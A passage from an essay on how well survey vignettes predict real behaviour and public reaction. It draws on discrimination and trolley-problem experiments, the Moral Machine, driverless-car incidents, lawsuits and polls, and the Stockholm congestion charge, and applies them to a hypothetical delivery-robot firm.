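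Researchers tested 280 students in Mannheim on an act that takes little effort. Half received an email, apparently sent to them by mistake, telling someone else that he had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other half saw a picture of the email and rated how likely they would be to point out the error. In the survey, 66.5% answered that they definitely would, but only 37.9% of the students who received the email did.

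The two groups matched better on what made students more helpful. Both were more helpful when the scholarship was worth €897 a month than when it was worth €100, and it made no clear difference in either group whether the winner's name was German or Arabic. But the match was only rough. The bigger scholarship raised the share of students who actually replied by about 20 percentage points, while it raised stated willingness to help by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most students who gave a rating had already chosen the top of the scale, so their answers had little room to rise.

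Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, reviewed 16 such comparisons and found a similar pattern. When acting required little sacrifice or norms were weak, vignettes often correctly identified the causes of behavior but overstated how many people would act. When norms were strong and acting required a large sacrifice, as in hiring and regulatory compliance, vignettes tended to get both wrong.

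The German result fits this theory well, since employers know they shouldn't discriminate and interviews take up staff time. The Swiss result fits less neatly. Voting no in a secret ballot is about as easy as clicking "reject" in a survey, but researchers describe the social norms differently. Petzold and Wolbring put the citizenship votes among situations with few social expectations, whereas Hainmueller and colleagues considered them a hard test because respondents might hide their prejudice. If researchers decide how strong a norm was after learning whether the survey worked, the theory can explain any result. The theory would be more convincing if someone classified the norms in a new set of cases before comparing survey answers with real decisions.

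Another possibility is that recruiters are often unaware of their own bias. A citizen who votes against Turkish applicants presumably knows it and can do the same in a survey, but a recruiter who skims a pile of applications may pass over a Turkish name without deciding to, and then honestly report that names don't matter.

A firm should be suspicious when residents say they would take costly action against it. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents of China about land disputes. Answers about imagined disputes greatly overstated how often people with real disputes had taken legal steps, especially expensive ones such as petitioning the government or going to court. Imagined and real disputes also gave different results about whether political connections and legal knowledge made people more likely to act. If the delivery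 firm asks residents whether they would sue over a blocked ramp, it should expect far more of them to say yes than would actually sue.

### Shocks for mice and for people

Few people have experienced the situations in moral dilemmas, which gives even more reason to doubt what they say they would do. For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked Belgian students to rate how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save several in ten trolley-style stories. One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time.

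Each student found two cages wired to an electroshock machine, with five mice in one cage and a single mouse in the other. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

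Of the students who stood in front of the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who read the description said they would. The students' answers to the trolley stories did not reliably predict who pressed it, but students who were more willing in those stories to sacrifice one person for several reported less doubt and discomfort about the mice.

This experiment is weaker evidence against surveys than it may appear, because the students were unsure whether the shocks were real. On average, they thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come. But only 12 said they were certain of this, and the results were similar without them.

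Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the trolley answers were significantly linked to what students said they would do to the mice and not significantly linked to what students actually did, but that the difference between the two links was not itself statistically significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment was too small to settle whether the links differed, but maintained that the group with real mice was large enough to reveal a link as strong as the one found for the imagined decision.

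In the published figures, greater willingness to sacrifice one for several multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 on paper and by 1.35 in the laboratory, where 1 would mean no link. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the laboratory figure runs from about 0.7 to 2.7. The laboratory data are therefore compatible both with no link and with one as strong as on paper.

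Bostyn and other researchers later replaced the mice with people and made the shocks real. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants. Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a set of imagined dilemmas. Two weeks later they met three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two were about to get a painful but safe shock. The participant could let that happen, or walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder so that volunteer got the shock instead.

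This time, people's answers to the imagined dilemmas predicted what they did, but not strongly. The research paper calls the prediction moderate, and Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

Participants then watched the volunteers receive the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Others gave reasons that the usual theories leave out. Some thought the two people sitting together at least had each other, and some preferred to leave it to fate.

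A survey about a single imagined shock can't predict a change of mind that depends on who has already been shocked. The delivery firm has the same problem if it asks about only one blocked ramp. Residents may judge a second incident differently if the robot blocked the same woman the first time, so the firm could write a vignette in which this has happened.

### Judging an act and doing it

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the students in the mouse experiment weren't asked whether pressing the button was morally right. The students who read about the cages were asked "Would you press the button?", so they had to predict their own behaviour. People are bad at this, partly because calm people struggle to imagine how they will feel under pressure.

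These predictions can err in either direction. In an earlier experiment by Colman and colleagues, participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. Among people who only imagined the choice, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would click. When the meals were real, 80% and 49% did. People overestimated how readily they would intervene here but underestimated it in the experiment with mice, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct both predictions.

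Bostyn and Roets replied that the two cases are very different. The children were far away and would have had no extra meals without the experiment, while the mice were in the room and apparently about to be hurt. This difference may well explain why the errors went in opposite directions, but a firm would need to know in advance which kind of case it had.

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended the use of imagined dilemmas, arguing that hardly anyone will face such a choice but nearly everyone judges the people who do. They called people "moral backseat drivers". Bostyn and Roets agreed that it is worth knowing how people think about imagined dilemmas even if the answers don't predict behaviour.

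Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, made a different objection. According to Bostyn and Roets's summary, they argued that trolley stories are meant to explore what goes on within people, such as why they accept diverting a trolley but not pushing a man in front of it, and don't have to show which individuals will act in a certain way. Bostyn and Roets answered that both kinds of research are worthwhile, and that their experiment had also compared average responses to an imagined and a real case.

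This distinction matters to the delivery firm because it needs to know whether residents in general will be angrier if it hides an accident than if it reports one, but it doesn't need to know which residents will react that way.

The reply about judgment seems mostly right for a firm that wants to predict public opinion. Newspaper readers, like survey respondents, only have to form an opinion; they don't have to interview anyone, go to court or shock a mouse. Forster and Neugebauer make a similar distinction and still recommend vignettes for studying attitudes and moral judgments.

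However, the reply shows only that failures to predict conduct are weak evidence against surveys of judgment, not that those surveys work. People might judge an imagined robot differently from a real one, even if they only read about both.

### Whether people take the scenarios seriously

People's answers about imagined cases might not match their real decisions because they don't believe the story. Bauman and colleagues found that many students laughed at trolley problems. They also report that two studies by Joshua Greene and others excluded participants who said they couldn't take the description seriously, about 5% in one study and 12% in the other. Among the remaining participants, doubts about whether the act would have the stated result still affected their choices.

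When people don't believe a scenario, their moral judgments about it may also lack the usual consequences. People tend to be uncomfortable around those who disagree with them about a moral issue they feel strongly about. Bauman and colleagues looked for this discomfort with trolley problems and found it only in the minority who thought the stories were fairly realistic, even though the others could also feel strongly about the right answer.

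That would be a serious problem for forecasting backlash, because a survey might correctly find that most people think an act is wrong without predicting whether they would shun or shout at anyone over it. But this was a small demonstration by critics of the method, and people who find a trolley story realistic may differ from everyone else in other ways.

Some evidence also suggests that disbelief has little effect on the judgment itself. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) gave 1,215 people either a standard trolley story or a version set in a television game show, in which contestants would lose money instead of their lives. On a seven-point scale, people rated the trolley story less believable (3.16) than the game shows (4.18 and 4.45). But their ratings of a story's believability barely correlated with their ratings of how right the act was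 (0.06). Disbelief could still matter if it made some people harsher and others more lenient, since the two effects would cancel out in the correlation.

Bauman and colleagues want researchers to keep using vignettes. They suggest more ordinary dilemmas, such as engineers weighing a product's risks and benefits, and the blocked ramp is already that ordinary.

But making an imagined case realistic doesn't guarantee that answers will match real decisions. The German employers saw applicants much like the ones they deal with at work, and answers to the Swiss paragraph that looked most like the leaflet didn't show the penalty for Turkish applicants. The firm may gain more from keeping its respondents interested than from making its vignette look like a newspaper article.

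### Judgments of real decisions

The most direct way to test the reply is to compare people's judgments of a real act with judgments of an imagined version. Gold and colleagues did this by running their game show for real, with 202 staff and students at the University of Leicester. Some played a quiz while the others watched on their screens. Players who answered enough questions correctly would win at least £10.

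Once six players had each won £10, the quiz stopped and a message said that five of them were about to lose their money. Another player or a member of the audience could press a button to prevent this, but then the sixth winner would lose £10. The remaining participants read about this choice on their screens and judged what the person ought to do. They were in much the same position as people following a news story, except that the event was happening in the same room.

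In the imagined version, people were more likely to say that an audience member should press the button than that a contestant should. The pattern reversed in the real version, where 67% of observers said that a player should press it and 47% said that an audience member should. A forecaster who relied on the imagined case would have been wrong about who observers thought should intervene.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it seems. The real quiz should be compared with the imagined show that also had £10 at stake. The difference between audience member and contestant just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in that imagined version and just passed it in the real quiz, where only 91 observers took a clear side. In both £10 versions, the person's role made no significant difference to judgments of how right or wrong it was to press the button. The volunteers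 for the imagined version also came from all over the world, not just from Leicester.

Two other results from the quiz are more useful to the delivery firm. About 78% of those who had the button pressed it, even though the average participant rated pressing it as slightly wrong. In most of the groups, a majority of observers also said the person should press it. People can evidently think an act is slightly wrong and still think someone should do it, so these are two more questions that a survey can't substitute for each other.

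Audience members, who had no winnings to lose, agreed more strongly than players that the person should press the button (5.92 against 4.79 on a nine-point scale). Gold and colleagues suggest that players may have found it easier to imagine being the one who lost out. When an online panel reads about a blocked ramp, most members are like the audience because they don't need the ramp, while wheelchair users are more like the players.

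The same three researchers later used the Ugandan meals to compare how people judged real choices with what people did. According to Colman and colleagues, participants could save five children's meals either by clicking a switch or, in a version modelled on the footbridge story, by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people thought clicking the switch was permissible than thought dragging the photo was, as they do with imagined trolleys. But the number who clicked did not differ significantly from the number who dragged.

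This is probably the best evidence that surveys can predict judgments better than they predict behaviour. People's judgments followed the familiar pattern even when the consequences were real, but their actions didn't clearly follow it. People who thought intervening was right were still more likely to intervene, so the result doesn't show that judgment and conduct are unrelated.

The most anyone lost in these experiments was a meal or a few pounds, and humans made all the choices. Accidents involving driverless cars are a closer comparison, because the public has judged real machines that hurt people.

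## Driverless cars: what the surveys predicted and what happened

Psychologists were asking people about the ethics of driverless cars before anyone could hail one, and the cars have since led to years of crashes, lawsuits and official orders. Few technologies allow such a long comparison between early surveys and later events. The surveys don't do well in this comparison, because the most famous ones asked whom a car should kill when it can't save everyone, and the public has mostly argued about other things.

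### Buying a car that might sacrifice its owner

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of a total of 1,928 Americans. *Science* published the study the following year. In the first survey, 76% of people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

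The third survey asked people to imagine that they were in the car with someone else, such as a relative. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that would make that sacrifice, the median was 19. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

Bonnefon and his co-authors called this a social dilemma, because people wanted everyone else to own the self-sacrificing car. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy themselves.

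A law requiring every car to minimise deaths could in principle solve the problem, but respondents disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might increase deaths overall by discouraging people from using a safer technology, though they warned that opinions on such a new subject might change.

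No one has been able to check that forecast, because governments haven't passed the law. Most people who travel in a driverless car today hire it for one trip, and they may never wonder how the company has programmed it. The reluctance to buy also depends on whether people imagine riding alone. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who did so slightly preferred the self-sacrificing car, and that most cars carry only one person.

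The surveys did have one small success. In October 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager told *Car and Driver* that the company's driverless cars would save the people inside. Critical headlines followed, as a reader of the 2015 results could have predicted. The parent company, Daimler, said that the magazine had misrepresented the remark and that neither programmers nor cars may weigh one life against another.

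Americans are still reluctant to buy driverless cars. Miami Herald's *Gallup* reports that about 19% said they would own or lease one in a poll released in April 2026. But fear that the car would sacrifice its passenger is probably not the main reason. When YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, the most common answers were technical malfunctions (59%), job losses for drivers (59%) and trouble with unexpected situations (53%). The list didn't include the risk of being sacrificed, so the poll can't rule it out as the main reason, but many people had more ordinary worries.

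### The Moral Machine

In 2016 some of the same researchers turned the dilemmas into a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment*, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, analysed almost 40 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 pictures of a driverless car that couldn't stop. In each one, the car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked the outcome they preferred.

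The site was in effect a very large conjoint experiment, randomly varying nine features of the choice, including the number of characters in each group, their ages, whether they were crossing legally and whether they were humans or animals. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other features, a young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Visitors also tended to save people of higher social status.

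The site's visitors were not typical of the public, since people found it for themselves and many of them were young, educated men. Collecting forty million decisions makes chance errors tiny, but it doesn't correct for who took part.

Bigman and Gray raised a different objection in *Nature* in 2020. The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that the car should treat two people equally. When Bigman and Gray added that option, most participants chose it, whether the two people differed in age, sex or status. In their view, the site had made people look more willing to rank lives than they are.

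The Moral Machine team defended its method in a published reply. Forced choices have some advantages. Someone who thought age irrelevant would save the young about half the time, so a gap of 49 points must reflect some real inclination. A direct question about equality also invites the respectable answer, as it may have with the German employers who treated Turkish names equally in a survey but not in practice.

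Bigman and Gray seem to have the better case, though, when the aim is to forecast public reaction. A person who has to choose between saving a child and a pensioner may pick the child and still be appalled to learn that a company has written an age preference into its software. A forced-choice question can't detect that reaction. The Swiss survey format that made people choose between two applicants had the same limitation.

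Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, the main official body to take up the question, also refused to rank lives. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* notes that the commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another. Its members were experts, not a sample of the public, so the decision doesn't show what most people want. But a carmaker that had used the Moral Machine to predict regulation would have expected the rules to rank lives.

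### The incidents that came

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff had shown officials video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its chief executive had already resigned, and in December of that year General Motors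 stopped funding the taxis.

A vignette that covered only the first few seconds of this accident would have been badly misleading, because readers would presumably have blamed the human driver, who hit the woman first and fled. Cruise's troubles came from what its car did next and from what the company told officials, and a survey could have tested reactions to both. The delivery firm's vignettes, which vary whether the company reports an accident, are closer to the Cruise case than anything in the Moral Machine.

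Other complaints concerned cars that hurt nobody directly. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted more than 50 times that year when driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. The problem continued after Cruise was gone. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has data showing that its cars have far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers, but *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

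California responded with rules that require companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and allow emergency officials to order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. If people had been surveyed on how acceptable it is to delay a fire engine, their average rating would have been very low and easy to guess. The firm would have gained more from learning that its cars were likely to cause such delays.

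In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a nine-year-old cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for counties to have a vote on driverless cars. Elon Musk replied that "many pets will be saved by autonomy" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

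The Moral Machine had included cats, and visitors saved them less often than any other character. That result is compatible with the shrine in the Mission District. Visitors were choosing between a cat and somebody else, while people in the neighborhood were reacting to the death of a cat they knew, which saved no one. Asking people which of two losses they would rather suffer doesn't measure how upset they will be when there is only one loss and no choice to make.

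In the most recent controversy, the California DMV took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A video also spread of a Waymo trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions.

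Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo had already suspended highway trips once and recalled about 4,000 cars, after 13 incidents in closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the November halt as the second of the year in California, and adds that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, which the order didn't cover. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

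If people judge machines by the harm they cause, as the American experiments on humans and machines suggest, they would have given a mild rating to a vignette about one empty car on a closed stretch of road. The regulator was worried about repetition, and pointed to "recurring incursions" that had continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem. A vignette could have mentioned the earlier incidents and the failed fix, but only if its writers had thought to include them.

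Neither the 2015 surveys nor the Moral Machine described any of these events. In their scenarios, the car had complete information about the situation and had to choose whom to harm, whereas in most of the real events it failed to recognize what was in front of it or underneath it.

A much simpler survey came closer to predicting what happened. In 2014 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan asked 1,533 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were about possible problems with self-driving vehicles, including equipment failures, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and vehicles "getting confused by unexpected situations". Most people expressed a good deal of concern. Nobody could have predicted the dragged pedestrian or the construction site in Burlingame from these answers, but a company that took them seriously would have worried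 about the right kind of problem.

The difference came from how the researchers chose their questions. Bonnefon and colleagues admitted that their dilemmas would be rare, but argued that programmers would have to decide what to do in them anyway, and that a few shocking cases would have an outsized influence on opinion. That was a reasonable argument in 2015, and single incidents did turn out to matter a great deal, but they were different from the dilemmas in the surveys. A delivery firm that asked residents whether its robot should hit a pram or a wheelchair would have less justification for focusing on such dilemmas, because it can read the complaints about its competitors.

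### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

One group of experiments did describe something that has happened repeatedly. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked whom people blame when a car that shares the driving with a human, as many now do, kills a pedestrian.

In one kind of car, like a Tesla on Autopilot, the machine drives and the human must watch and take over if necessary. In the other, the human drives and the machine is supposed to step in. In some stories only one driver, human or machine, made a mistake, by steering the car off a safe course and into a pedestrian. In others both did, because the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to step in. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far it had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The table combines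 the two ratings, as the researchers did, and comes from their first study, with 786 Americans in September 2017.

| Who was driving | Who made a mistake | Rating for the human | Rating for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, with human watching | Human only | 87 | 16 |
| Human, with machine watching | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
| Machine, with human watching | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Human, with machine watching | Both | 78 | 53 |

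When the machine alone made a mistake, people blamed it about as much as they blamed the human when the human alone made one. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, regardless of which was supposed to be driving. This is an exception to the usual finding that people judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents.

People seem to have blamed the machine less when a human was present. In a second study, a fully driverless car that failed to swerve scored 76, while a car that made the same mistake with a human on watch scored 60. People didn't think the machine was less competent than the human, so low expectations can't explain the difference. The pattern disappeared in a third study, where the car had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, which is another reason to doubt that answers to dilemmas apply to ordinary crashes.

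Awad and colleagues predicted from these results that the public would under-react to faults in partly automated cars and that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers. Lawsuits would then put too little pressure on companies to improve their designs.

Their preprint cited the press coverage of a real crash as a sign that its findings had external validity. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's occupant. Neither he nor the car had braked. The press concentrated on him, and spread a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, for which investigators found no evidence. But the crash came before the experiments and helped to inspire them, so the coverage can't count as a successful prediction.

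The death of Elaine Herzberg is a fairer test, because it happened in March 2018, after the researchers had collected their data. An Uber test car failed to recognise her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and hit her while the safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. These decisions fit the forecast, although prosecutors have to consider what the criminal law allows as well as whom they blame.

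### A jury in Miami

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle whose owners were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. McGee settled with the victims, but Tesla went to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

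The case is close to the third row of the table. The machine was driving, the human was supposed to be watching, and neither stopped the car. The jurors blamed the human more, as the experiments had predicted, and they put a larger share of the blame on the human than the survey respondents had. The respondents' scores were 73 for the human and 57 for the machine. Converting these to shares of the total is crude, because they come from two separate scales, but it gives the human only 56% of the blame.

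The damages, however, show that the jury didn't let Tesla off lightly. It set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% of that was about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which only Tesla had to pay. These made up more than four fifths of Tesla's bill of about $243 million, and no question about dividing blame would have predicted them.

Punitive damages punish a company's conduct, and the jurors had heard a lot about Tesla's. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system, starting with the name Autopilot, and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. They also said Tesla had failed to hand over data from the crash, which an expert working for the victims later recovered. The vignettes specified only who was driving and who failed to swerve. Details about a company also changed how angry people were in the experiments on discrimination,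 so it isn't surprising that Tesla's behaviour mattered to a jury.

One verdict isn't enough to show that the experiments were right about blame and wrong about juries. It came from a few people who heard one pair of legal teams, and another jury might have divided the responsibility 50-50. In two California trials in 2023, juries found for Tesla after crashes that the plaintiffs attributed to Autopilot. Those verdicts fit the forecast of lenient juries better than this one does. Companies also settle many of the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a verdict aren't a representative sample.

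Tesla said it would appeal. An appeal wouldn't do much to settle the matter, because appeal judges look for legal errors. They could strike out the punitive damages without casting doubt on how the jurors felt about the company.

A firm could learn more by running the missing experiment. It could give half its respondents only the facts of the Key Largo crash and the other half the same facts plus the claims about marketing and withheld data, then ask both groups to divide the responsibility and to decide whether Tesla deserves punishment. If the added claims changed the answers about punishment much more than the division of responsibility, the survey would have reproduced what the jury did.

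### Whether society will accept a death

The same week that the Waymo killed KitKat, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was interviewed at a technology conference in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* (2025) recounts that the interviewer asked her to imagine that self-driving vehicles reduced traffic deaths overall, but that one of them eventually killed somebody. Mawakana thought that society would accept the death. Daily Dot quotes her as saying of the day that happens, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when,'" and adds that many people found this callous.

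Mawakana's forecast is hard to check because "accept" can mean several things. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* takes her to mean that a death wouldn't threaten the company's existence. She may well be right in that sense, since the Cruise accident didn't stop people from riding in other companies' cars. Waymo's trips rose from fewer than 1 million in 2023, the year of the accident, to 4 million in 2024 (Contrary Research, 2025). The forecast is much more doubtful if it means that most people would find the death acceptable.

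A man died in a crash involving a Waymo in August 2026. Dallas police said another car had struck him first and thrown him against the Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Cruise accident began in a similar way. The man's death is a poor test of the forecast, which was about a death that people would blame on the robotaxi.

The polls give some reason for doubt, because most people don't share the thought experiment's assumption that driverless cars make roads safer. In YouGov's survey of May 2026, only 21% of Americans thought that widespread use of driverless cars would reduce road deaths and injuries, while 34% thought it would increase them. When asked which was safer to ride in, 65% chose a car driven by an average person and 7% chose a driverless car. People have to believe that driverless cars make roads safer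 before they can accept a death in exchange for that safety. Waymo's own figures might persuade them, but evidently hadn't persuaded most people by May.

### What the polls showed in 2026

Americans were wary of driverless cars in every major poll of the year. YouGov found that 71% wanted more regulation, including 49% who wanted much more, and that 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town, while 31% supported them. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 30% of all respondents strongly opposed and 8% strongly in favour. In February, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, the British were the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

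People's trust in a self-driving car depends on what it is carrying. In a J.D. Power survey, 54% of people had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. Bonnefon's respondents also became warier when they imagined a relative in the car, and this may prove to be the most durable finding of the 2015 study.

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while the share who would consider using it rose. As with the delivery robots, people can disapprove of a service and still use it, and the onlookers and the customers may be different people.

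The 2015 surveys also found a gap between approval and use, but in the opposite direction, with people approving of a car they wouldn't buy. Those surveys, by Bonnefon and colleagues, could have prepared a forecaster for the gap in the Waymo result, but anyone who had concluded from them that approval exceeds use would have got its direction wrong.

Even in 2026, most respondents were judging driverless cars without having ridden in one. Only 19% of YouGov's respondents said that driverless taxis were available where they lived, and 3% had taken one there. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports that about 7% of Americans had ever ridden in a self-driving car, a little higher than Pew's 5%. Use isn't much higher in Los Angeles, where anyone can order a ride. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County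 residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most remained sceptical of its safety.

Most of the 51% of Americans who say they oppose driverless taxis in their town are predicting how they would feel about something they haven't lived with. In Pew's survey, 40% of the few people who had ridden in a driverless car chose one of the top two comfort ratings for riding in one. Only 5% of people who had never ridden in one did so, though people who were comfortable with the idea were surely also more likely to try it.

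## How public judgment changes once a technology is in use

Americans who oppose driverless taxis may change their minds once the taxis arrive in their town. People often judge something new by linking it to something familiar. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, Eliasson (2014) uses this idea from social psychology to explain how Stockholm residents came to accept a charge on drivers that they had opposed. Someone who has never thought about such a charge may link it to taxes, which they dislike, or to clean air, which they like. That is why campaigners argue over whether to call it a "car toll" or an "environmental charge".

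An opinion formed before a technology launches tends to be unstable, because little knowledge or experience supports it. A resident who has never seen a delivery robot might associate it with job losses or with a toy, and rate a scenario in which it blocks a ramp accordingly. After the launch, the same resident can base that rating on experience with the robot.

### What a launch changes

After a launch, some people try the product or see it at work. Eriksson and colleagues found a link between experience of AI and acceptance in a single survey, but following people over time is more informative. *Exploring resistance to implementation of welfare technology in municipal healthcare services* describes care staff who feared that an unstable monitoring system would harm patients, and who became less sceptical as the system grew more stable. They worked with the system throughout, so seeing it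 work probably changed their minds, rather than experience alone. Similarly, Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that people's attitudes to ethical advice from AI changed when they saw how good it could be.

Habit can make people more accepting of a technology even if they see no benefit in it. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which technologies from early portable cameras to drones caused alarm and later came to seem normal. But a list of only the technologies that people now accept makes acceptance look inevitable, because it leaves out any that people still reject.

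News coverage and political parties can also sway people who never encounter the technology. Coverage varies by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that the North American articles leaned towards caution.

Finally, a launch can change who is affected. Ten robots on a university campus mostly get in the way of students, while a citywide service affects everyone who uses a pavement. If the firm relies on a survey about the campus, it could misjudge how the public will see the citywide service, even if the survey was accurate and nobody changed their mind.

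### The Stockholm congestion charge

Good surveys from both before and after a launch are rare, but researchers in Stockholm asked nearly the same question six times between 2004 and 2011. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls, but afterwards the party agreed to a trial in return for the Green party's support for its national government. According to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, the trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006, and drivers paid €1 to €2 per trip into the city, up to €6 a day. The city held a referendum that September on whether to keep the charge.

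The surveys asked, "How would you vote in a referendum about congestion charges in Stockholm?" People could answer "certainly yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "certainly no" or "don't know", except in 2010, when the choices were "yes", "no" and "don't know". The "yes" column below leaves out people who answered "don't know", and the last column includes them.

| Survey | Area | Respondents | Yes | Certainly no |
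|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2004 | County | 1,600 | 43% | 41% |
| Autumn 2005 | County | 1,600 | 34% | 46% |
| April 2006 | County | 1,600 | 53% | 35% |
| December 2007 | City | 3,040 | 65% | 16% |
| 2010 | City | 2,946 | 67% | – |
| 2011 | Urban core | 1,837 | 68% | 14% |

In the referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge. A prediction based on the last survey before launch would have picked the wrong winner and underestimated support by 19 points. The April survey, taken four months into the trial, almost exactly matched the vote. Access Magazine (2016) gives slightly different figures, 54% for the last poll during the trial and 52% for the vote, but also concludes that the poll was a good predictor. However, the April survey did not indicate that support would rise another 12 points by the end of 2007. About 3 of those points may be due to the change of area, since support was usually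 a little higher in the city than in the county.

Eliasson shows that people's beliefs about the charge's effects hardly changed, so seeing the benefits doesn't seem to explain the rise in support. Traffic in and out of the inner city fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30–50%. Yet belief in the benefits rose only a little when the charge began and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

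Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. Drivers who often paid the charge were the most hostile group, yet their support rose from 15% to 53%. Support also rose among people without a car.

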